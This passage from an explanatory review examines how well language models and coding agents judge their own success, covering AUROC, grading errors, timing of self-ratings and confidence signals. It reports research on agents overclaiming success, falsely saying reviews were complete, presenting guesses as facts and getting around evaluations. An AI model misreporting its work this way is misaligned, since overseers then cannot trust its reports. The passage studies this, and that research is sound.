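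Raising the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, lowered the accuracy of all four models. For three of them, the normalised information changed by only 0.009 to 0.027 between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0. Lowering the temperature would give those three more right answers without making their confidence a better guide to which answers are wrong. The confidence of the fourth, Llama-3-8B-Base, became clearly more informative as its accuracy fell.

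The subject of the questions made a larger difference. Every model's confidence was least informative on science and technology questions. Gemma's confidence removed 8% of the uncertainty on those questions and 28% on popular culture questions, so one overall score would mislead a user who mostly asks about science.

### A finding that came from the marking

The third version of Cacioli's paper, from July 2026, withdraws the second version's finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence, because the program that marked the answers was biased by their length. In the second version, ranking the models by accuracy on TriviaQA gave the exact reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was.

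The program accepted an answer if it matched one on a list or was spelled very similarly. It often rejected a correct answer inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote longer sentences than others. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed it to accept any response that contained a listed answer and recalculated everything.

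| Model, on TriviaQA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Normalised information before | Normalised information after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 43% | 48% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 43% | 56% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54% | 58% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60% | 63% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral had seemed to be both the least accurate model and the one with the most informative confidence. After the correction, it ranked third of the four models on both accuracy and information. The rank correlation between accuracy and information weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was zero on Natural Questions. With only four models, −0.80 is weak evidence, since random rankings give a correlation at least that negative one time in six.

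The results on temperature, subject and accuracy gains broadly held, though some details changed. These figures are still provisional. People checked a further 630 answers from seven models and found that 18.4% of those the new program still rejected were correct. This rate differed between models by a factor of 2.4. Meanwhile, other work had begun to cite the early results. *Before You Interpret the Profile* (April 2026) describes the study as finding "fully inverted rankings", which the third version does not report.

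### What marking errors do to resolution

Every measure of resolution compares confidence with a record of which results succeeded. If the record contains random errors, real successes and failures end up mixed together in both groups, which makes confidence look less informative than it is. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive the effect on AUROC. Their result simplifies to

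$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)(a + b - 1)$$

where $a$ is the share of results marked as successes that really succeeded, and $b$ is the share marked as failures that really failed. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula in which only the error rate matters. The two agree when half the results are successes.

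The effect of marking errors on measured AUROC can depend heavily on the base rate of success. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80 and 10% of the marks are wrong at random. If half the tasks succeed, the measured AUROC is 0.74. If 90 tasks in 100 succeed, nine of those successes are marked as failures, along with nine of the ten real failures. Half of the recorded failures are then false and the measured AUROC drops to 0.65, so the same marking becomes less adequate as models improve.

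Incorrect grading is already a concern for coding agents. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised set of programming tasks, repaired or retired 480 of the original 731. Grades on some of the original tasks could be wrong, and agents could also get around the evaluation. The best systems now solve almost every task in the revised set, so a few wrong grades could account for a large share of their recorded failures.

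Marking errors related to confidence do more harm because they can also make resolution look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues compared eight confidence signals using seven ways of marking answers, and changing only the marking changed which signal looked best. One common signal multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer, so long answers get low confidence. Some common marking methods that count the words shared with a reference answer also penalise long answers. A long correct answer then receives both low confidence and a failing mark, which is wrongly counted as the signal detecting an error. Answer length alone did well as a confidence signal under such marking, but came last when another language model judged the answers.

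Cacioli's results show the same kind of distortion. Correcting the marks lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.79. Removing random errors would have raised it, so the wrongly rejected answers must have been disproportionately low-confidence ones.

With coding agents, the usual problem is a wrong patch that passes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) explains that the developers' tests in SWE-Bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, may not run all the code that a patch affects, or may accept behaviour that is only superficially right. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems in which 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect on average. The effect depends on how confident the agent was in them. Of the 60 failures of agent B, in the example at the start, 15 had 90% confidence and 45 had 70%. Suppose that the tests wrongly pass ten of them:

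| Failures that wrongly pass | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81 |
| Ten with 90% confidence | 0.90 |
| Ten at random | 0.75 |
| Ten with 70% confidence | 0.70 |

Inflated scores seem most likely when a coding agent tests its own work. If its tests have the same gaps as the evaluator's, a wrong patch that passes both will make the agent confident, and the evaluator will count it as a success.

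Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using tasks with exact checks, such as unit tests, or averaging the AUROCs from several language-model judges. With one judge, the standard deviation of the result could reach 0.04. Averaging over four judges roughly halved it, and using more than about ten helped little further. Exact checks remove this random variation, but a test suite that misses a bug will pass the same wrong patch every time. Averaging does not remove bias that all the judges share. Santilli and colleagues advise checking judges against human marks before using them on a new task, and warn against using the same model as both the judge and the source of confidence.

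### What to report for a hundred pass-or-fail tasks

With about 100 pass/fail tasks, AUROC is the best main measure of resolution, reported beside the success rate and the number of failures. It works directly on any confidence scale, while measures based on signal detection theory require the evaluator to sort continuous values into bins. Its formula also doesn't depend on the base rate, which is why *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) uses it for experiments with outcome rates from 6% to 83%. AUROC can still depend on task difficulty, so models should attempt the same tasks. Even then, a stronger model's few failures may be subtler and harder to detect.

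The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mainly on how many tasks have the rarer outcome. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, its confidence follows one bell curve for successes and another of equal width for failures, and the AUROC is 0.75. The 95% interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.85 if 50 tasks fail and from about 0.59 to 0.91 if ten fail. If only three fail, the interval includes 0.5, the value expected by chance. Rahnev excluded people who were right less than 60% or more than 95% of the time because their scores can be unstable. An agent that nearly always succeeds needs more or harder tasks before anyone can judge its resolution.

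To compare two models, an evaluator can use a paired bootstrap, as *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* did. With 100 tasks, this means drawing 100 at random from the set, with repeats allowed, and calculating the difference between the two models' AUROCs on that sample. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. Without pairing, two models that each succeed on half of their tasks would need AUROCs about 0.13 apart for a clear result. Pairing helps if the same tasks tend to produce the same errors in both models. Differences of 0.02 between models on a 100-task leaderboard are mostly noise.

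A report should give the error rate among the most confident results alongside AUROC, because users often want to know how many of those results are wrong. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports this rate, AUROC with its interval, and the Brier score for models that assign a probability to their chosen option. Solar Decide had a slightly higher AUROC than Kev 4B (0.81 against 0.78), but 10.8% of the answers to which it gave at least 90% were wrong, compared with 3.0% for Kev 4B. The report should also include the number of confident answers, since Kev 4B gave only 199 on the 1,273 questions and Solar Decide gave 1,017. With 100 tasks, the error rate among confident results is very uncertain. Even if none of 30 highly confident results fails, the true failure rate could be almost 10%.

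M-ratio is worth reporting only if the task is a two-way decision, and even then 100 tasks is a small sample. Normalised information is optional, and with this few tasks it needs the shuffling correction. A list of each task's confidence and outcome is more useful than either measure, because others can use it to calculate whichever measure they prefer.

A hundred tasks are also few enough for people to check the marking. They should read all the recorded failures and a sample of the passes at high and low confidence, without seeing the confidence values. If the rate of marking errors differs between confidence levels or between models, the evaluator should correct the marks and recalculate before making any comparisons.

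## Can an agent judge its success better before, during or after the work?

People can often judge their performance better once they have tried the task. In the face-recognition experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, confidence stated after each answer predicted accuracy much better than forecasts did. An agent should have a similar advantage, because by the end of a task it has read the code, run commands and seen error messages. But two sets of experiments on software repairs found that models gain surprisingly little from judging their success after the work. Agents that search the web for answers seem to gain a great deal.

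The timing of a rating also limits what a user can do with it. The user can use a forecast to avoid starting an attempt that is likely to fail, or a rating during the work to stop one early. A final rating comes too late to save the time and compute spent on the attempt, but it can help the user decide whether to accept the result.

### Forecasts on short coding tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) first showed models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 short Python problems from the BigCodeBench collection, and asked each model to forecast how likely it was to solve each problem in a single attempt. They warned the models that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. Separately, they had the models write the code, and compared the forecasts with the results.

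They turned off extended reasoning for this experiment because a model that reasons at length before replying could solve the whole problem first. It would then be judging a finished answer rather than forecasting.

Every model overestimated how many problems it would solve, but most had an AUROC above 0.5, so their forecasts gave some indication of which problems they would fail. More capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success. The Claude family was an exception, as its stronger models were less overconfident and apparently had higher AUROCs than its weaker ones. But most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

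### Confidence after every tool call

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues followed agents through longer tasks. They ran 499 of the 500 tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported problem in a real software project. On each task, the agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After each call, the researchers asked the agent how likely it was to fix the problem with the calls it had left. They asked once more after it had submitted its solution. They stressed in the instructions that accurate estimates mattered more than success.

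The researchers tested ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two. Only four (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) separated successes from failures significantly better after submitting than after the first tool call. The researchers had expected estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each task. If half of the 499 tasks fail, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so a large improvement in the other six models would probably have been visible. Models that reasoned before replying did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

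All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value, because they quickly became confident about tasks they would complete and slowly became just as confident about many they would not. Suppose an agent starts by giving itself a 70% chance of success on every task. After ten calls, it gives itself 90% on the tasks it will complete and 75% on the others, and after forty, 92% and 90%. Its average confidence rises throughout, but its ratings best separate the two groups of tasks after ten calls.

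Several Sonnet models recovered some resolution when the researchers asked them to reflect on the submitted solution. The researchers now asked whether the edits had fixed the issue, whereas during the work they had asked whether the agent would eventually fix it. Looking back at a definite result may have helped, but the experiment did not test the effect of the wording separately.

### Forecasts and reviews by a second instance

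*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared judgments made before, during and after work on 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where a typical fix changes about 100 lines across four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and new instances of the same model estimated each attempt's chance of success. Forecasters saw only the task and the project's code. Reviewers saw the project with the finished patch (the proposed changes) applied. Both could read and search files, but had read-only access so that they could not see test results. Some reviewers were asked simply to judge the patch, and others were told to look for bugs first.

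| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average confidence before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average confidence after, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average confidence after, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
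| AUROC after, looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Average confidence was at least 20 percentage points too high in every case. Gemini's forecasts averaged 99%, so they could barely distinguish one task from another.

For all three models, forecasts made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, even though reviewers had more information. The evidence for this is weak. The 95% intervals for GPT's AUROC are 0.50 to 0.75 for forecasts and 0.46 to 0.70 for reviews, and Claude's are 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. Even if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all point the same way one time in four. Judging from the width of the intervals, a difference as large as Claude's would reach significance with about 450 tasks, and one as small as GPT's with about 1,900, though comparing the two ratings task by task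 might reduce these numbers.

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a reviewer is swayed by how plausible a patch looks, while a forecaster has to think about what makes the task hard. In one task, an agent had to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The forecaster put the chance of success at 45%, because the agent would need to know the exact name of an internal setting without looking it up. The reviewer saw a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed. This one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

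The tasks came from SWE-Bench Pro before its revision, so marking errors may also have lowered the AUROCs and hidden a real difference.

The researchers also tried combining the forecast with the ordinary review. Taking the lower of the two estimates gave better calibration, and taking the higher gave better resolution in two of the three models. For GPT, the lower estimate had an ECE of 0.32 and an AUROC of 0.57, compared with 0.44 and 0.68 for the higher. With so few tasks, the difference in AUROC may be due to chance.

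### Doubt that did not follow failure

For ratings during the work, a new instance read the record of the attempt when the agent had taken 25, 50 and 75% of its steps.

| | 25% of steps | 50% of steps | 75% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT: average confidence | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| GPT: AUROC | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gemini: average confidence | 87% | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini: AUROC | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
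| Claude: average confidence | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude: AUROC | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Confidence fell in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. It fell about as often in successful attempts as in failed ones, so the drops are weak evidence that the models noticed things going wrong. Claude's confidence fell further in successful attempts (by 46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). That difference is barely significant (p = 0.04) and may be a fluke, since the researchers tested three models. Gemini's AUROC rose as its confidence fell, but the drops were not significantly related to the outcome.

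Calibration improved even though the models got no better at telling successes from failures. GPT's ECE fell from 0.32 to 0.19 while its AUROC stayed at 0.53. Claude's ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.19 by the halfway point, while its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Both models started out far too confident, so a general loss of confidence brought their average confidence closer to their success rate. By the last check, Claude's average confidence was 10 points below its success rate. A user who stopped attempts when confidence dropped would have stopped them almost regardless of whether they were going to succeed.

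### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' study grew more confident as they worked, while all three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study grew less confident. The most obvious difference between the studies is who judged the work. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, in the same conversation. That agent had chosen the approach itself and could see its earlier estimates. Kaddour and colleagues gave the record to a separate instance and told it to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion. Most unfinished attempts contain false starts, so a reader looking for confusion will probably find some in good attempts as well as bad, which would explain why confidence fell so evenly.

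However, the studies also used different models, and Kaddour and colleagues' tasks were harder. Some working agents also lose confidence in their own work, as Barkan and colleagues found with GPT-4o. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate themselves at every step of long research tasks, and their average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end. So who judges the work probably isn't the whole explanation. A proper test would ask the working agent and a separate instance the same question about the same attempts at the same moments.

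Whether an agent's confidence rises or falls matters less to users than whether it changes differently in successful and failed attempts. In both studies, confidence often changed similarly whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

### Research tasks, where the last rating was best

Li and colleagues found a much clearer benefit of waiting until the end. They gave five open-weight models difficult questions that required many web searches, with eight attempts at each question. The average AUROC of stated confidence was no more than 0.60 halfway through, below 0.70 when 90% of the work was done, and 0.85 at the end. It made little difference whether the agent stated its confidence along with a tool call, in its text before the call, or in a separate model call.

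Of the attempts that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% had failed, but these failures were slightly less than half of the total. The same cut-off applied halfway through was right only 68% of the time, compared with 62% for predicting that every attempt would fail.

The researchers attribute the late jump to changes of direction. An agent may try several leads in turn, so its confidence halfway through is often about one that it later drops. On BrowseComp, one of the three sets of questions, the agent changed direction at least once in 87% of attempts, and the average was 8.5 changes. Before the last change, confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome. Five steps after it, the correlation had risen to between 0.3 and 0.5. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the work, confidence at the end was 15 points higher in correct attempts and 6 points lower in incorrect ones.

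Changing direction is harder in programming, where earlier commands have already altered the files. Li and colleagues therefore expected early ratings to be more informative there. They tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks:

| AUROC of stated confidence | 20% of steps | 50% | 70% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
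| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

On the programming tasks, early ratings were more informative than on the research questions, and agents changed direction less often. But the last rating was still the most informative for all three models, and the final AUROCs were far above those of Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers. One likely reason is that these agents could run their programs and see the output, while the reviewers could only read code. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison does not prove this. The results still count against any general rule that agents judge their programming work best before they start.

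### Hard tasks and bad attempts

An agent forecasting its success before it starts knows only the task, so it has no basis for giving one attempt at that task a better chance than another. Any resolution in its forecasts comes from telling easy tasks from hard ones. An agent reviewing its work afterward can also notice that an attempt went wrong.

How much a review can add to a forecast depends on how often attempts at the same task end differently. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this across 147,002 recorded attempts by coding agents. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all attempts at a task end the same way and around 0 if the task makes no difference. It ranged from 0.71 to 0.82 in their four datasets, so an agent's success depended mostly on which task it had. A review could therefore improve little on a good forecast, which may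 help explain why hindsight added so little in the studies of software repairs.

Srinivasan and colleagues also trained monitoring programs to predict the outcome from the early part of an attempt. These programs could rank different tasks to some extent. But a fine-tuned language model that had read the first 20,000 tokens did no better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task, with an AUROC of 0.50 (interval 0.48 to 0.51). By that point, agents had already run tests in 88% of the attempts in the main dataset. The agents might know something that an outside monitor cannot see, but an ordinary AUROC cannot show this because it mixes comparisons between different tasks with comparisons between attempts at the same task.

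The distinction matters when a user runs an agent five times on one task and wants to keep the best result. A forecaster with a high AUROC across tasks would not help the user choose, because it would have given all five attempts the same rating.

### Why people gain more from hindsight

Part of the human advantage comes from how the experiments were designed. In the face-recognition studies, all witnesses had the same view of each face, so they had little reason to make different forecasts. Coding tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, and a model can infer much of a task's difficulty from its description. Agents can therefore base their forecasts on more information than the witnesses could.

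Witnesses and agents also differ in the evidence they gain later. A witness looking at a lineup can feel how strongly a face matches memory, and wrong faces usually match less well. An agent that has finished a patch has code that it wrote to look like a solution, and a wrong patch may look as convincing as a right one. Barkan and colleagues cite two studies, by Cash and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, in which many models were more overconfident after answering a single question than before answering it.

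Nobody has tested people on the same long programming tasks, and Barkan and colleagues say doing so would be expensive. Programmers who review their own finished work may well be overconfident too. The comparison with witnesses supports only the narrower claim that attempting a task improves confidence judgments when the attempt produces evidence that differs between success and failure. Attempting the research questions seems to produce such evidence, since an agent that finds a page matching every clue has good reason to believe its answer.

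### Asking for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues designed their second kind of review to make reviewers less trusting of plausible patches. They instructed the reviewer to find edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail before estimating the probability that it was correct.

In one task, an agent had to make a library catalogue return an extra identifier for books. Its patch added the identifier to a list of fields to fetch. An ordinary reviewer found this consistent with the existing code and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response. It put the chance at 25%, and the patch did fail.

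Across all the tasks, the bug-finding prompt improved calibration in every model. But most patches were wrong, so a prompt that simply lowered reviewers' confidence in every patch would also have improved calibration. Kaddour and colleagues therefore compared how much confidence fell on patches that passed and on patches that failed. A larger drop on failed patches means the reviewer has found something that distinguishes them. If the drop is equal, subtracting a constant from the original ratings would improve calibration just as much.

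| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in confidence on patches that passed | 11 points | 5 points | 8 points |
| Fall in confidence on patches that failed | 12 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| p-value for the difference | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| ECE, ordinary review and bug-finding | 0.42 and 0.30 | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.37 and 0.24 |
| AUROC, ordinary review and bug-finding | 0.58 and 0.55 | 0.51 and 0.57 | 0.55 and 0.64 |

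The bug-finding prompt simply shifted GPT's confidence ratings. The researchers confirmed this with Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from stated confidence to observed success rate. Applied to GPT's ordinary reviews, it reduced ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding prompt. The corrected ratings would still be of little use for choosing which patches to check, because their AUROC stays at 0.58.

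For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failures than on passes, and AUROC rose. A useful prompt should have this effect, but the difference between failures and passes is not statistically significant for either model. If the prompt affected passes and failures equally, a difference as large as Claude's would appear by chance about 9% of the time.

Even if the improvement is real, bug-finding reviewers may have done better because they read more code, not because of the wording. They took 23.4 steps on average and cost $0.52 per patch, compared with 12.7 steps and $0.23 for ordinary reviewers. Giving ordinary reviewers the same number of steps would separate the two explanations.

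The bug-finding reviews still gave worse forecasts than assigning every patch the model's success rate would have. Their Brier scores were 0.31 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.26 for Claude, compared with 0.23, 0.17 and 0.20 for the constant forecasts. As with agent B at the start, overconfidence raised the scores by more than any separation of successful from failed patches lowered them.

The shift-or-signal test is easy to apply to any new way of asking for confidence, since it needs only two ratings of each result and a record of which results succeeded. It compares averages, so it can miss changes in the order of individual ratings. Evaluators should therefore also report the change in AUROC.

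### Newer models in a simulated home

All the models in these experiments date from before mid-2026. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight more recent ones, including versions of GPT-6 and Claude 5.5, on 100 household tasks in a simulator, such as finding bread, eating it and lying down. Each model controlled a simulated person through text commands and received a picture of the scene at every step. It predicted before starting which of the task's requirements it would meet, updated the prediction during the work, and judged at the end which ones it had met. Each time, it also stated its confidence that its list was exactly right.

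AUROC was higher after the work than before in five of the eight models:

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | 0.77 | 0.74 |

With 100 tasks per model and no published intervals, most of these changes are too small to interpret. The values are also not comparable with those for coding agents, because they measure a model's confidence in its judgement of whether it succeeded, not its confidence that it succeeded, so a model that is 95% sure it failed, and did fail, counts as right.

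All eight models described the outcome more accurately after the work than before it, though they still overestimated how much they had completed. The later judgements had an advantage because the simulator sometimes interfered in ways the models could not have predicted, such as making the person drop an object.

Yang and colleagues also found that when a model believed it had made progress during a task, it usually became more confident of the final outcome, even if the progress was imaginary. One model that had to eat bread ate an aubergine instead and was 96% sure that this counted as progress. Confidence rose less after false progress than after real progress, so the size of the rise still gave some information about whether the progress was real. Imaginary progress could also explain why the Sonnet models slowly became confident about software tasks they were going to fail.

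Agents that run scientific experiments make similar mistakes. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) compares agents' verdicts on their own experiments with the logged results. In a contest to speed up model training, agents claimed improvements several times more often than they achieved them, because random variation between runs was larger than the effect of most changes. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real. On a second benchmark, experiments that agents described as improvements were no more likely to beat the best earlier result than experiments they did not comment on.

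### Claims that the work is done

Agents usually report on their work without giving a percentage. A message that says "Done" is a confidence rating with only two levels, and researchers can measure its resolution in the same way. Let $H$ be the share of successes that the agent reports as successes, and $F$ the share of failures that it reports as successes. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = 0.5 + \frac{H - F}{2}$$

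An agent that always claims success has $H = F = 1$ and an AUROC of 0.5. Some agents come close. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) found that an agent tested on business software almost always reported success, whether its solution was good, mediocre or wrong. The suggested cause is that faulty code produces an error message, while a poor business decision does not. The agent may treat a program that runs as a completed task.

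*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also describes agents making general claims from partial evidence. Of the false claims it collected, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but the changes were in the wrong copy of the project. The tests provided evidence about the code but could not detect that mistake.

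AI developers now track false claims of this kind in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives a dishonest code summary rate of 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises another part of that card, covering 886 sessions of everyday use inside Anthropic. In some of them, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

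To calculate resolution, evaluators need to know how often an agent correctly reports success as well as how often it falsely claims success. An agent could have a low rate of false claims by doubting everything.

Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service, and to explain how they had scoped the review. The researchers then checked the record of tool calls, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. The agent explicitly claimed to have covered everything in 53% of those incomplete reviews, did not mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in 20%.

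In the best case, every agent that read all the files reported this correctly. $H$ would then be 1 and $F$ would be 0.80, so the AUROC for completeness would be 0.60. The same calculation gives best-case AUROCs for individual models ranging from 0.52 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.70 for Claude Opus 5. To report accurately, these agents only had to check the record of opened files already in their context, not predict the results of hidden tests.

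Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read every file.

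## Which signal of confidence carries the most information?

In most of the experiments on timing, researchers asked the model to rate its own chance of success. Confidence can also be inferred in other ways, and different signals can rank the same answers quite differently. In one recent study of small models, agreement among repeated answers was the most informative signal, but in models that reason at length before answering, the model's stated confidence usually did better. Measuring agreement also takes more compute, because the model has to answer each question several times.

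### How researchers measure confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it answers "Canberra". The user can also ask it to state its confidence as a number, usually from 0 to 100, or as a phrase such as "almost certain". Treating the phrase as a probability requires giving it a value, for example by asking people what they take it to mean or by checking how often answers with that phrase are right.

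Models produce token probabilities as they write, by assigning a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "Canberra" gives the probability of that exact answer. Researchers often average the logarithms instead, so that long answers don't automatically score low. Both measures depend partly on wording. The model may divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", although both are right. A false sentence can also score high if each word follows naturally from the last, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

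The model can also check its own answer. Researchers show it the question with the answer "Canberra", ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability it gives to the word "True". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called this P(True). If $\ell_T$ and $\ell_F$ are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", a common version is

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\ell_T - \ell_F)}}$$

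A self-check requires an extra call to the model, so to be worthwhile it should outperform token probabilities, which require no extra call. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) applies this standard by comparing self-checks with both the sum and the average of the log-probabilities.

To measure agreement, researchers ask the same question $M$ times with some randomness in the model's choice of words. Confidence in an answer $a$ is the share of the samples $a_1, \dots, a_M$ that match it:

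$$C_{\text{agreement}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

If eight of ten samples are "Canberra", confidence in that answer is 0.8. For longer answers, another model usually has to group the samples that mean the same thing.

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations, the numbers its layers calculate as it processes text, whether the model's answer is right. Researchers train the probe on activations recorded from many questions whose correct answers they know, without changing the model.

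Stated confidence and agreement need only the model's text. Token probabilities and P(True) require access to the model's probabilities, and a probe requires access to its internal activity, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

### The first comparisons, 2022 to 2023

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the token probabilities of the largest models were well calibrated. On open questions, P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones, and it worked better when the model first saw several of its other answers to the same question. Adding solved examples to the prompt improved calibration but had little effect on AUROC.

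Companies then began to train chat models on human feedback, which tends to make their token probabilities overconfident. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether asking a model to state its confidence as a number would work better. Most companies did not publish token probabilities, so the researchers estimated the probability of each answer from ten samples, which amounts to measuring agreement among the samples. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, expected calibration error was 0.14 for agreement and 0.07 for a stated number. Confidence stated in words did about as well as numbers.

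The result established stated confidence as a practical method, but it mostly concerned calibration. After temperature scaling of both signals, ChatGPT's Brier scores were almost equal (0.142 for agreement and 0.138 for stated confidence). For Claude 1, agreement was clearly better (0.117 against 0.160). The "AUC" that Tian and colleagues also report is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered. It depends on how often the model is right, so it is not comparable with AUROC.

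Xiong and colleagues found that five models of the time mostly stated confidence between 80 and 100%, in multiples of five. Better prompts reduced calibration error, but wrong answers remained difficult to identify. Repeated sampling made them easier to identify. In one comparison, methods that used the model's internal probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.605, compared with 0.522 for methods that used only its text, so neither was much better than chance (0.5).

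### Stated confidence, agreement and a probe on the same questions

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg compared three signals directly in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (October 2026). They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of factual questions and three sets of mathematics problems, with 500 questions in each set. The first signal was the model's stated confidence, which in the main comparison was one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea". The second was agreement among ten sampled answers. The third was a probe of the model's activity at the end of the question, before the model had written anything.

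All three signals were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly:

| | Stated confidence | Probe | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, ten bins | 0.033 | 0.034 | 0.068 |
| Reliability term | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Resolution term | 0.032 | 0.052 | 0.064 |
| Resolution term as a share of the uncertainty term | 16% | 25% | 31% |
| Brier score | 0.171 | 0.152 | 0.147 |

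Someone choosing a signal by ECE would have picked stated confidence, the least informative of the three, whose resolution term was half that of agreement.

Stated confidence has a low ECE because it was adjusted. The models' raw stated confidence was far too high, so Ghosh and colleagues rescaled it to fit observed success rates, separately for each combination of model and question set. If a label reveals little about whether an answer is right, answers with that label succeed at about the base rate, so the adjustment moves the label close to that rate. In nine of the ten combinations behind the table, adjusted stated confidence never exceeded 50%.

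Confidence like this can hardly have a high ECE. For a group of answers with confidence $P_k$ and success rate $s_k$, and a base rate of $\bar{s}$,
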